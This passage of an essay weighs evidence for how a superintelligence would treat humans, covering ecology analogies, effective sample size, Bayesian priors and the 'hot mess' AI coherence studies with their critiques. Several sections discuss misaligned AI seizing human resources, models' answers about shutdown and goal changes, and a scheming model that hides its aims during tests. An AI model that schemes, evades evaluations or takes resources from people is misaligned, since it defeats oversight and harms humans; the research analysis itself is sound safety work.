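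If McCluskey is right, how a superintelligence treats humans depends less on whether it understands ethics than on how much it would have to give up to treat them well. It might have so many resources that it would hardly notice the sacrifice, but that would help humans only if it cared about them at least a little. A billionaire could easily afford to save every ant on a building site, but developers bulldoze sites without saving the ants.

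### The argument from ecology

Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from nature, arguing that species with different aims rarely destroy each other and usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. In mutualism, both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. Humans similarly protect honeybees, which pollinate crops. An example of avoidance is a swimmer moving away from a jellyfish, because wiping out jellyfish would be far more trouble. Indifference is the most common relationship, and it is how humans treat most plankton.

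On this view, a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy us, but also to trade with us or find resources elsewhere. So, the argument goes, greater ability alone gives no reason to expect a worse outcome than we see among species in general.

The argument usefully corrects the idea that powerful agents destroy whatever they can. Humans have left alone many species that they could exterminate, and most relationships between species are not wars. But the count of peaceful relationships is misleading in two ways. A survey of living species leaves out the worst cases, which are the species humans wiped out. Most species have also never had anything that humans badly wanted, so an average that includes plankton and jellyfish is a poor guide to what happens to animals that live on good farmland.

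The argument also works best when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A wolf that attacked young geladas would have to face the adults, and rival gangs often leave each other alone because they would lose too much in a war. When the gap in power is large, the weaker side can no longer do enough damage to deter an attack. Suppose an AI would lose 10 units of value by leaving some farmland to humans and 50 by taking it by force, so it does better to leave the land alone. If it becomes a hundred times better at using force, it would lose only 0.5 by taking the land, and it now does better to take it unless the loss from sharing has also fallen below 0.5.

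Sharing can come to require less sacrifice. Higher crop yields, for example, let farmers abandon poor fields in New England, and forest grew back. An AI that could get all its energy and materials from space might have little use for farmland. But the sacrifice won't necessarily shrink as fast as the effort needed to use force. Over most of human history it did not, and people cleared forests faster as their tools improved.

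Mutualism has a similar weakness, because it lasts only while the weaker side has something to offer. Humans might trade with ants if they could talk to them, and an AI could certainly talk to us, but communication does not keep the weaker side useful. Horses understood their drivers well enough and were still replaced. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work. Americans made this change because machines did the same work for less, not out of hostility to horses, and a superintelligence could probably do most human work for less too.

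## Counting how many independent cases there are

A new observation adds little if you could have guessed it from the earlier ones. If you want to find out how many people watch television, for example, asking one member of a household helps, but asking the rest of the family adds much less. The evidence from known minds may therefore be more limited than it looks, even though Elinder and Erixson had records on 1.2 million people, Gómez and colleagues covered 1,024 mammal species, and about eight billion humans are alive today.

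Humans are not independent examples of minds, because they share a body plan, a brain design and almost all of their evolutionary history. Someone who has met a thousand people can safely predict that the next one will fear injury and care what others think. That person may still be surprising in other ways, but will add very little to what we know about minds in general.

### Effective sample size

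Statisticians describe this loss of information with the effective sample size. *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) defines it as the number of uncorrelated observations that would give the same precision as the correlated ones.

Suppose we average some trait over *n* cases. If the cases are independent and each has variance σ², the average has variance σ²/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows because the cases' peculiarities cancel out. If every pair of cases has correlation *r*, some of those peculiarities are shared and do not cancel, and the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. A smaller number of independent cases would give the same variance, and that number is

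effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For 40 species with *r* = 0.5, this is 40 / 20.5, or about 1.95. Doubling the number of species to 80 raises it only to 1.98. With *r* fixed, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many cases we collect. Eight billion humans would therefore count as 100 cases if *r* were 0.01, 10 if it were 0.1, 2 if it were 0.5, and 1.1 if it were 0.9.

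Medical researchers use this formula when they recruit patients in groups. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, studied 8,808 patients from 73 practices in and around Vermont. Here *r* is the share of a trait's variation that lies between practices rather than within them. It was 0.288 for whether patients had a routine kidney test on time, which depends a lot on the doctor. With about 120 patients per practice, the 8,808 patients count as only about 250 independent patients for that trait. For the patients' sex, *r* was 0.038, so they count as about 1,600.

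When we predict how a superintelligence would behave, kinds of mind take the place of the practices, and *r* is the share of the variation in behavior that lies between kinds. In the invented table of agents A, B and C above, *r* is 0.94, so the nine agents count as about three. Nobody knows the real figure, because estimating it would require several kinds of mind with comparable abilities. It probably differs between traits, as it did in Vermont. Practically all humans care about staying alive, for example, but vary widely in generosity.

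Much of the disagreement about human evidence is in effect about *r*. If humans are a tight cluster in the space of minds, as Bostrom thinks, *r* is close to 1 and Steinhardt is right to call humanity a single data point. Someone who thinks saints and tyrants differ about as much as minds ever do should use a much lower *r*.

The discount applies only to conclusions about nonhuman minds. The count may also differ in an argument about causes that treats each human as a separate case of a brain learning its values.

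Human societies are not independent cases either. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies in 1888, Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently, since neighbours might have copied one another or inherited a custom from the same source. The same question applies to moral progress. Nearly every country has outlawed slavery, but many did so under pressure from Britain or as colonies of countries that had already abolished it, so the bans amount to far fewer than 190 independent discoveries that slavery is wrong.

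### Related species

Comparing species instead of people still gives fewer independent cases than there are species, because species are also related to one another. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagines a biologist who plots brain size against body size for eight species. If the eight are really four pairs of close relatives, the two members of each pair will be much alike, because they have had little time to diverge. The biologist then has nearly four independent points, and a standard test that assumes eight will too often find a relationship that does not exist.

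Felsenstein's "worst case" has 40 species in two groups of 20. He simulated two traits that evolved randomly and independently of each other. Neither group showed a significant relationship between the traits, but the two groups had different averages, and a line can always be drawn through two averages. So a test that treated all 40 species as independent found a statistically significant trend. Felsenstein calculates that the data contained closer to 3 independent points than 40.

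The same thing could easily happen with intelligence and conduct. Suppose 20 species of ape were all cleverer and gentler than 20 species of monkey. The apes might all have inherited their gentleness from one ancestor that became gentle for a reason unrelated to intelligence, such as a change of diet. The comparison would therefore be weaker evidence that intelligence makes animals gentle than it looks.

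Felsenstein's solution is to compare differences between species. The difference between two sister species, such as chimpanzees and bonobos, depends only on what has happened since they split, so it is independent of the difference between another such pair. Continuing down the family tree, a biologist can extract *n* − 1 independent differences from *n* species. This requires a reliable family tree and a reasonable model of how the traits evolve. The method is unnecessary if the traits adapt almost instantly to each species' present environment, but Felsenstein doubts this happens often.

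How much information is lost also depends on what we want to estimate. *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation* (Ané, 2008) covers estimating a trait of a common ancestor from its living descendants. For this purpose, 49 mammal species counted as 6.11 independent ones, and 25 plant species as 5.54. Adding more species can't raise the number above a limit set by the oldest branches of the evolutionary tree. If the ancestor's descendants split into two lines, and neither line split again until halfway to the present, the limit is four. In both the mammal and plant trees, about 15 well-chosen species gave nearly as much information as the full set.

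But Ané also proves that estimates of the relationship between two evolving traits keep improving as species are added. This helps Sumner's argument, which depends more on a relationship between intelligence and conduct than on an average. A large enough study of animals could in principle measure that relationship accurately. It would still be a relationship among evolved animals, though, and the primate studies so far have found little sign of such a relationship.

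### What one case does to a prior

Suppose humanity counts as one case, and a favourable one. The best-known method for learning from so little evidence is Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* out of *n* cases have had a trait, the rule gives the next case a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of having it. With one favourable case out of one, the probability that the next is favourable is 2/3.

How much one case changes the probability depends on the rule's starting assumption that every possible share of well-behaved minds, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. Statisticians call this a Beta(1, 1) prior. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works roughly as if one had already seen *a* good cases and *b* bad ones, so the probability after *s* good cases out of *n* is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which favours shares close to 0% or 100%, gives 3/4 after one good case. The table adds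 three other priors.

| Prior | Probability of good conduct at the start | After one good case | After one bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | 50% | 52% | 48% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 55% | 5% |

The result mostly reflects what each person assumed at the start. The good case is the same in every row, yet the result ranges from 18% to 75%. Even two people who both start at 10% can end up at 18% and 55%, because the second person suspects that minds are nearly all good or nearly all bad, which makes a single example very informative to them.

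The last column matters because people disagree about whether humanity is a good case or a bad one. An optimist might point to the abolition of slavery, and a pessimist to the extinction of the moa. Applying Laplace's rule correctly, the optimist would get 67% and the pessimist 33%.

A single case can also change the probabilities of different claims by different amounts. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She knows that Wales and the United States exist but not how many people live in either. If she starts by treating every split of the population as equally likely, her own birth in Wales should raise her probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. By the same calculation, observing one good mind raises the probability that most minds are good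 to 3/4, but raises the probability that the next mind is good only to 2/3. Alice's reasoning is sound, but it favors the wrong country, since Wales has about 3 million people and the United States has more than 300 million.

Laplace warned against relying on his rule when better information is available. He used it to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understands what causes day and night should be far more confident.

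### Life on Earth as a single case

Astronomers have the same difficulty when they try to estimate how common life is, because Earth is the only planet known to have any. Life appeared here fairly soon after the planet cooled, which many people take as a sign that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They treated the origin of life as a random event with some fixed rate per billion years on planets like the young Earth, and tried three priors for the rate.

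Spiegel and Turner concluded that life starts easily when they used a prior that made all rates equally likely, and that it hardly ever starts when they used one that made all average waiting times equally likely. The evidence from Earth made almost no difference to either answer. It did matter with a third prior, which gave equal weight to each power of ten, but there was still a 12% chance that the rate was below one per billion years. They think the third prior best represents ignorance.

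The early date is also weaker evidence than it looks. The first organisms took nearly four billion years to evolve into people. If evolution usually needs that long, anyone who asks the question today must live on a planet where life began early, even if it began late or never on most others. Spiegel and Turner compare how long life took to appear with the longest it could have taken and still produced people by now. If it took 0.2 billion years out of a possible 3 billion, the evidence favours a high rate of life arising over a very low one by about 15 to 1. If it took 0.8 billion out of 0.9 billion, which they also consider possible, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1.

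Studying a single case more closely can still help. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses newer research that dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. With this date, the odds that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions are at least 13 to 1, compared with less than 4 to 1 when based on the oldest fossils. Kipping cautions that the new date may be wrong and that Earth's conditions may be extremely rare. Historians could similarly learn more about why humans spared some weaker groups and not others, but their findings would apply most reliably to minds like ours.

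We can infer even less from Earth without the date. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) uses only the fact that life exists here to estimate a lower limit on the chance of life on a habitable planet. If the galaxy has 10,000 such planets, the limit, at 95% confidence, is about 1 in 20 with an optimistic prior, 1 in 18,000 with a neutral one, and about 1 in 280 trillion with a pessimistic one.

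### Observation selection

Balbi and Lingam use an urn of red and white balls to illustrate a further problem. If somebody draws one ball and it is white, that is some evidence that most of the balls are white. But if you are asleep during the draws and somebody wakes you only when the first white ball appears, you will see a white ball whether the urn is nearly all white or has just one white ball. Seeing it is therefore almost no evidence about the other balls.

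Humans may not be a random draw from clever species. A species can ask how a superintelligence would behave only if it is clever enough to imagine one, social enough to exchange ideas, and able to build on what earlier generations learned. Brilliant animals that lived alone and attacked every neighbour would never have invented writing or computers.

Suppose two galaxies each have 100 intelligent species. In one, 90 of the species cooperate well enough to develop science, and in the other only 20 do. In both galaxies, every species that develops enough science to ask about superintelligence will find that it is cooperative. We therefore can't tell which galaxy we are in from the cooperation of the species that ask.

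Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* that even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets with life, every civilisation would find that such intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

Whitmire (2025), however, argues in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* that our existence can be evidence for a hypothesis even though we could not have observed our absence. Some philosophers hold that we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. The first galaxy has 4.5 times as many species that ask the question, so on this view our existence favours it by 4.5 to 1. Critics object that the same principle would make us nearly certain that the universe is full of observers before we had made any astronomical observations.

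Brewer and colleagues reject that principle but would probably still give the human case some weight. In their approach, a reasoner can belong to a reference class whose other members can't reason, as long as the class is large enough for the question. If humans are a draw from all clever species, including those that never ask anything, our cooperation again favours the first galaxy by 90 to 20, or 4.5 to 1, the ordinary weight of one random case. So the argument is largely about whether humanity counts as one case of cooperation or as none.

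Observation selection affects some traits more than others. A species needs cooperation among its own members to develop science, but it does not obviously need to be kind to outsiders. The campaigns against slavery and whaling are therefore better evidence for optimism than humans' ability to cooperate on research.

Selection effects weaken the pessimist's evidence too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans caused mass extinctions as their technology advanced, including the loss of all other human species, and are now firmly the dominant tool-users. If the first species to become dominant usually prevents others from doing so, then nearly every species that asks about superintelligence will have displaced its rivals. It probably also had to clear a lot of land to grow enough food to support scientists. Intelligent species that stay in a small area and leave their neighbours alone might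 be quite common, but they would not be building computers or asking about superintelligence.

Disasters create a similar bias. If clever species often destroy themselves, the survivors will see no such disaster in their own history and may overestimate how peaceful or careful they are.

### Octopuses, crows and other clever animals

Spiegel and Turner say that finding a second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence than anything we can learn from the first. Our existence required life to start once, but not twice. Clever animals outside our own line of descent are useful for the same reason. Humans could have asked the same questions even if octopuses had never become intelligent.

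In convergent evolution, unrelated lineages develop similar traits separately. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, and it lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

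These animals also have very different brains. *The Cosmic Zoo* notes that octopuses and vertebrates have completely different nervous systems, and that about two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are outside its brain. We may therefore learn more about minds in general from a crow or an octopus than from another ape. Ané's results on family trees suggest the same, since a few distant relatives provided most of the information.

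Some clever animals also seem to have developed kindness separately. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* reports that elephants, whales and dolphins, and certain birds independently evolved traits very similar to those of apes, including altruism, compassion and grief, but also envy. An optimist could argue that intelligence and compassion appeared together several times, which would be hard to explain as an accident of primate history.

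These lineages are hard to count as independent cases because they faced similar problems. Marino (2008), in *Beautiful Minds*, explains that convergence comes from adapting to similar environments, and that an animal's environment includes its companions. Whales and primates live in very different places, but social pressures seem to have shaped the minds of both. If so, their compassion may come from group life and have little to do with their intelligence. Octopuses are a useful check because they became clever while living mostly alone. They show little sign of compassion, and some eat other octopuses. This is only one lineage, but it counts against the idea that intelligence is enough to produce compassion.

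Suppose we count apes, elephants, whales and dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses as six cases. If the correlation between them is 0.2, their effective sample size is 3, and if it is 0.5, their effective sample size is 1.7. So they add something to the human case, but less than six independent cases would.

The correlation is unlikely to be very low, because all six have much in common. Natural selection shaped them all to survive and leave offspring. They all have bodies that need food, can be injured, and eventually die. Shulman and Bostrom add that their common ancestor already had a nervous system, and perhaps some obscure genetic feature that made later intelligence possible. None of them can copy its mind or move it to a new body, though an artificial mind might be able to do both. Whether today's AI systems count as new cases is a separate question.

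The other animals hardly help with the farmland question. No crow or octopus has ever been able to take whatever it wanted from every other species, so we can't know what it would have left for them. The other human species might have given us a second case, but they were our close relatives, and the last of them died out tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

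## Extending a trend beyond the smartest known agents

However many independent cases we have, they include only agents that already exist. To predict a superintelligence from them, we have to extrapolate, that is, extend a trend beyond the range of the data. Statisticians have a formula for how much accuracy a prediction loses as it moves away from the data, but it leaves out the largest source of error in this case.

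### The error of a straight-line prediction

Suppose we measure the intelligence *x* and the conduct *y* of *n* agents, draw the best-fitting straight line through the points, and use it to predict the conduct of a new agent with intelligence *x*\*. The standard error of that prediction is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*\* − *x̄*)² / *S*ₓₓ).

Here *s* is the typical distance between an agent's conduct and the line, *x̄* is the average intelligence in the sample, and *S*ₓₓ is the sum of the squared differences between each agent's intelligence and that average.

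The 1 under the root accounts for differences in conduct between agents of equal intelligence. The 1/*n* accounts for the error from a small sample, which may put the whole line too high or too low. The last term accounts for error in the slope, which hardly affects predictions near the middle of the data but affects them more the farther they are from it.

With 30 agents and intelligence measured in standard deviations, *S*ₓₓ is 29. For a new agent 2 standard deviations above the average, the root is √(1 + 1/30 + 4/29), or about 1.08, so the error is only 8% larger than *s*. At 10 standard deviations, which would be an IQ of 250 if scores that high were meaningful, the root is √(1 + 1/30 + 100/29), or about 2.12. The error has roughly doubled, which seems a small increase for an agent five times as far from the average.

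More data seems to remove even this added uncertainty. With 1.2 million people, as in the Swedish study of intelligence and good deeds, the factor at 10 standard deviations is 1.00004. Taken at face value, this means we can predict the conduct of someone with an IQ of 250 about as well as that of an average Swede.

This is absurd because the formula holds only if the relationship stays a straight line all the way to *x*\*. Between the ages of five and ten, children grow about six centimetres a year, in nearly a straight line. If we applied the formula to data on a million such children, we would conclude that we can predict a 30-year-old's height about as precisely as an eight-year-old's, and we would predict a height of about 2.6 metres.

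Sometimes the line must bend. A straight line through the Swedish figures on charitable giving would pass 100% of men at about 12 standard deviations above the average. We can't tell from the data whether the true curve levels off near 100%, levels off much lower, or turns down.

We could fit a curve with one steady bend instead of a line. The table shows how this changes the factor that multiplies *s*, assuming intelligence in the sample follows a bell curve.

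| Standard deviations above average | Straight line, 30 agents | Curve with one bend, 30 agents | Straight line, 1.2 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 13 | 1.00 |

The choice between the line and the curve hardly matters near the data. At 10 standard deviations, the curve's error is six times the line's, although both come from the same 30 agents. With 1.2 million people, the curve's factor also falls to about 1.00, but this assumes that the bend continues at exactly the same rate. Even a large sample can reveal a bend only if it starts within the range of the data.

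We can test extrapolation on the data we have, for example by fitting a line to the less intelligent half of the sample and seeing how well it predicts the other half. If the line fails over that short distance, we should not trust it over a longer one. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the line will hold further out. A line fitted to the heights of children aged five to seven would predict the height of ten-year-olds very well, but it would greatly overestimate the height of adults.

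### A survey of intelligence and coherence

One trend that people have tried to extend to superintelligence is in coherence, or how consistent an agent's goals are. In many arguments that a superintelligence would be dangerous, it relentlessly pursues a single goal. Humans, the smartest animals we know, are not much like that. They break resolutions, change their minds and undermine their own plans.

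In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that agents become less coherent as they become more intelligent. If this trend continues beyond humans, a superintelligence might cause terrible accidents, but it would be unlikely to take over the world in pursuit of one mistaken goal.

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory with a small survey, which *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes again alongside newer experiments. He recruited 14 volunteers, all with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up separate lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five volunteers, including one of those four, then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and the other six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein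 did not tell the volunteers what he expected to find.

Living creatures that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. The same was true among organisations and among AI models. But this is another case of an offset between categories, because AI models were ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. A forecast for a superintelligence would therefore depend on whether we treated it as a cleverer AI model, a cleverer creature or something like a very clever company.

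The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Even the intelligence rankings had oddities, such as only two of the five raters, by one reader's count, putting the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive, which seems right.

Rankings are also particularly hard to extrapolate, because they show which of two entities is more intelligent but not by how much. A superintelligence would take first place whether it was slightly cleverer than everything else or a million times cleverer, so its rank would not give us an *x*\* to put into the formula.

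### Objections to the survey

Clever behaviour may only look inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and that we understand fewer of the things crows do. Simple things may seem coherent because a short description covers nearly everything they do. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water may seem coherent even though it will never pull the lever, however dry it gets.

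The instructions to the raters made this worse by combining several questions. Raters had to judge how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour, and also how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of the newer experiments, points out that an entity can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. Someone with a family, a career and three hobbies has no single goal but may manage all of them well. A person who keeps making the same resolution and abandoning it a week later is incoherent in a more damaging way, and only this kind of incoherence would make a superintelligence bad at getting what it wanted.

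The choice of organisations may also have created a trend where none exists. An organisation can become well known for being clever or for being single-minded, and one that is neither will rarely be listed. The less clever organisations on the list will therefore tend to be the single-minded ones, so intelligence and coherence would seem opposed even if they were unrelated among organisations in general. This explanation works less well for animals and plants, since species such as oaks did not become well known by being single-minded.

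The most important objection is that, even if the trend is real, an agent can become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of it that the agent uses coherently. If total ability rises a hundredfold while the coherent share falls from 80% to 20%, effective ability still rises 25-fold. A person is surely less single-minded than an amoeba, but people kill vast numbers of amoebas whenever they clean a sink, mostly without noticing. To conclude that humans would be safe, we would have to know that coherence falls faster than ability rises, and we cannot learn that from a pair of rankings.

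Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledged that the trend might not continue. A sufficiently intelligent agent might examine its own behaviour and use its intelligence to become more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organisation with a mission. The trend would then change at levels of intelligence beyond the range of the data. He suggested watching for this change, and said we should worry more if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

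### Bias and variance in AI models' errors

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions about AI models with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times, usually 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1. They compare errors that are mostly bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and errors that are mostly variance to industrial accidents. As an example of such an accident, their summary describes an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

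The ratio can give surprising results, as the table shows for three imaginary models answering a question whose correct answer is A. The table uses the Brier score, one of the study's error measures, which adds up the squared differences between a model's answer and the truth across all the options.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
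| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A random guess among A, B, C and D | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The best of the three models has the highest error-incoherence, well above that of the model that guesses. This ratio describes the kind of errors a model makes, so a model that makes very few errors can still score close to 1.

Hägele and colleagues ran their main experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Companies have since released much stronger models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that had to pass automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt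 at a question about being disconnected.

The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was highest on the questions where these models wrote the longest reasoning before answering. It was also higher for software repairs that took more steps.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may still cause this scatter. A short argument can perhaps make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can support nearly any of them. The experiment does not rule out this explanation, and if it is correct, the result reveals little about the models.

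Settings that let a model reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also made errors less scattered, reducing variance in proportion to the number of attempts, as expected from theory. But averaging works only for tasks that can be restarted, which excludes tasks like running a power plant.

### Larger models

Extending the trend to a superintelligence requires knowing how error-incoherence changes with ability, and the results so far are mixed. Hägele and colleagues used model size as a rough stand-in for intelligence and tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Error-incoherence fell with model size on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise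 on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The largest model had about 5 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the smallest. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the larger models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This experiment isolates the pursuit of a goal better than a science quiz does, but finding the single lowest point of a bowl is very different from pursuing the goals of a superintelligence.

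The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM objects that this is selective, since error-incoherence fell or stayed level in most comparisons as models got larger. Gemma 3's, for example, fell in four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions. Hägele and colleagues' summary now describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, which fits the results better but leaves no clear trend to extend.

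The result on length of reasoning is stronger, but it is hard to apply to a superintelligence, which might need almost no time for a task that takes today's models a long time. If taking farmland from humans were easy for it, the results on easy questions, where larger models became more consistent, would be more relevant.

### Variance and dangerous goals

Even a clear trend in error-incoherence would be weak evidence about whether an AI had dangerous goals. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. By this measure, a superintelligence that could defeat humans at anything might be more incoherent than they are.

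Bias is also a poor proxy for a wrong goal, since someone can make the same arithmetic mistake every time while still trying to get the right answer. The small models in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they could not work out the steps, and there is no reason to think they had a different goal.

A schemer, which hides its real aims, would be especially hard to detect this way. During tests it would try to give the answers its developers wanted, and it would probably slip now and then. Its results would look like the last row of the table, with few errors and a high share of variance. The test would detect those slips without revealing the schemer's real aims.

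Some variation is also deliberate. The best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's choices vary from game to game. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that a measure like this could wrongly count such play as noise.

Another commenter defends the paper, though they think a well-calibrated reading would call its evidence extremely weak. A model that was very good at achieving goals in general but had picked up the wrong one would usually know which action served that goal best, so it should fail in the same way each time. If capable models fail in scattered ways instead, that is some evidence that they do not combine great skill with a wrong goal. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the ratio has nothing to do with misalignment, but it works only for an AI that acts on its goal while people are testing it.

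A reply on behalf of the research team accepted some of the criticism. It said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

The revised paper also gives a reason to doubt the optimistic extrapolation. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. A more capable model should have less of the first kind of bias, and less variance, but there is no reason to expect less of the second, since the model is already doing what its training rewarded. If the objective was badly chosen, nearly all the remaining error would eventually be bias, and the ratio would fall towards 0 however high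 it had been among weaker models. Hägele and colleagues say that they worry about this, and that the objectives in their own tasks were not badly chosen to any meaningful extent.

They also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect incoherence, because systems that steadily pursue one fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. RobertM quotes a reply from the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Training produces those anyway, because developers select for them. The argument therefore has the same flaw as treating a superintelligence's goals as a random draw from all possible minds.

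Other critics think the distinction between bias and variance is too coarse. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) argues that a model can pass its tests consistently while its answers gradually drift away from reality, and that the ratio would not reveal this. Kinne has founded a business around a method for detecting such drift, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But she is right that the ratio needs a known correct answer, which most decisions in government or business don't have.

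*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* looks instead at why models behave inconsistently. A model may lose track of important information during a long task, fail to look for it, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Only the last is a problem with its values. The post proposes testing for lost information by repeating the important information just before the decision and seeing whether the error disappears. It predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency, but gives no data. The test is worth running because, if the prediction is right, better memory alone could make future models much more consistent.

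An incoherent superintelligence could also be dangerous. Suppose it had no lasting goal of taking our farmland but had a 1% chance of taking it on a whim in any given year. The chance that it would do so at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It might later give the land back, but people could starve before then.

### Other measures of coherence

Researchers have measured coherence in other ways, and the trend depends on which measure they use. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Cycles were rarer in larger models, so coherence rose with scale by this measure. In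 the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used outcomes from the same list in a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when each is compared with the same statement. For example, if it prefers a law protecting part of a forest to some unrelated outcome, it should prefer a law protecting the whole forest to that outcome at least as often.

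On average, the models passed in about 60% of comparisons. Results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not rise steadily with scale.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle model did best in both columns. Reasoning helped at every size. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that errors become more scattered as reasoning gets longer, because Ajayi and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues mostly compared longer reasoning with shorter. The pass rate of another model, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning switched on.

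The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the models' choices moved in the right direction. When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose directly between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time. So the models could usually identify the better version, but their choices did not always reflect this when they compared the versions with something else.

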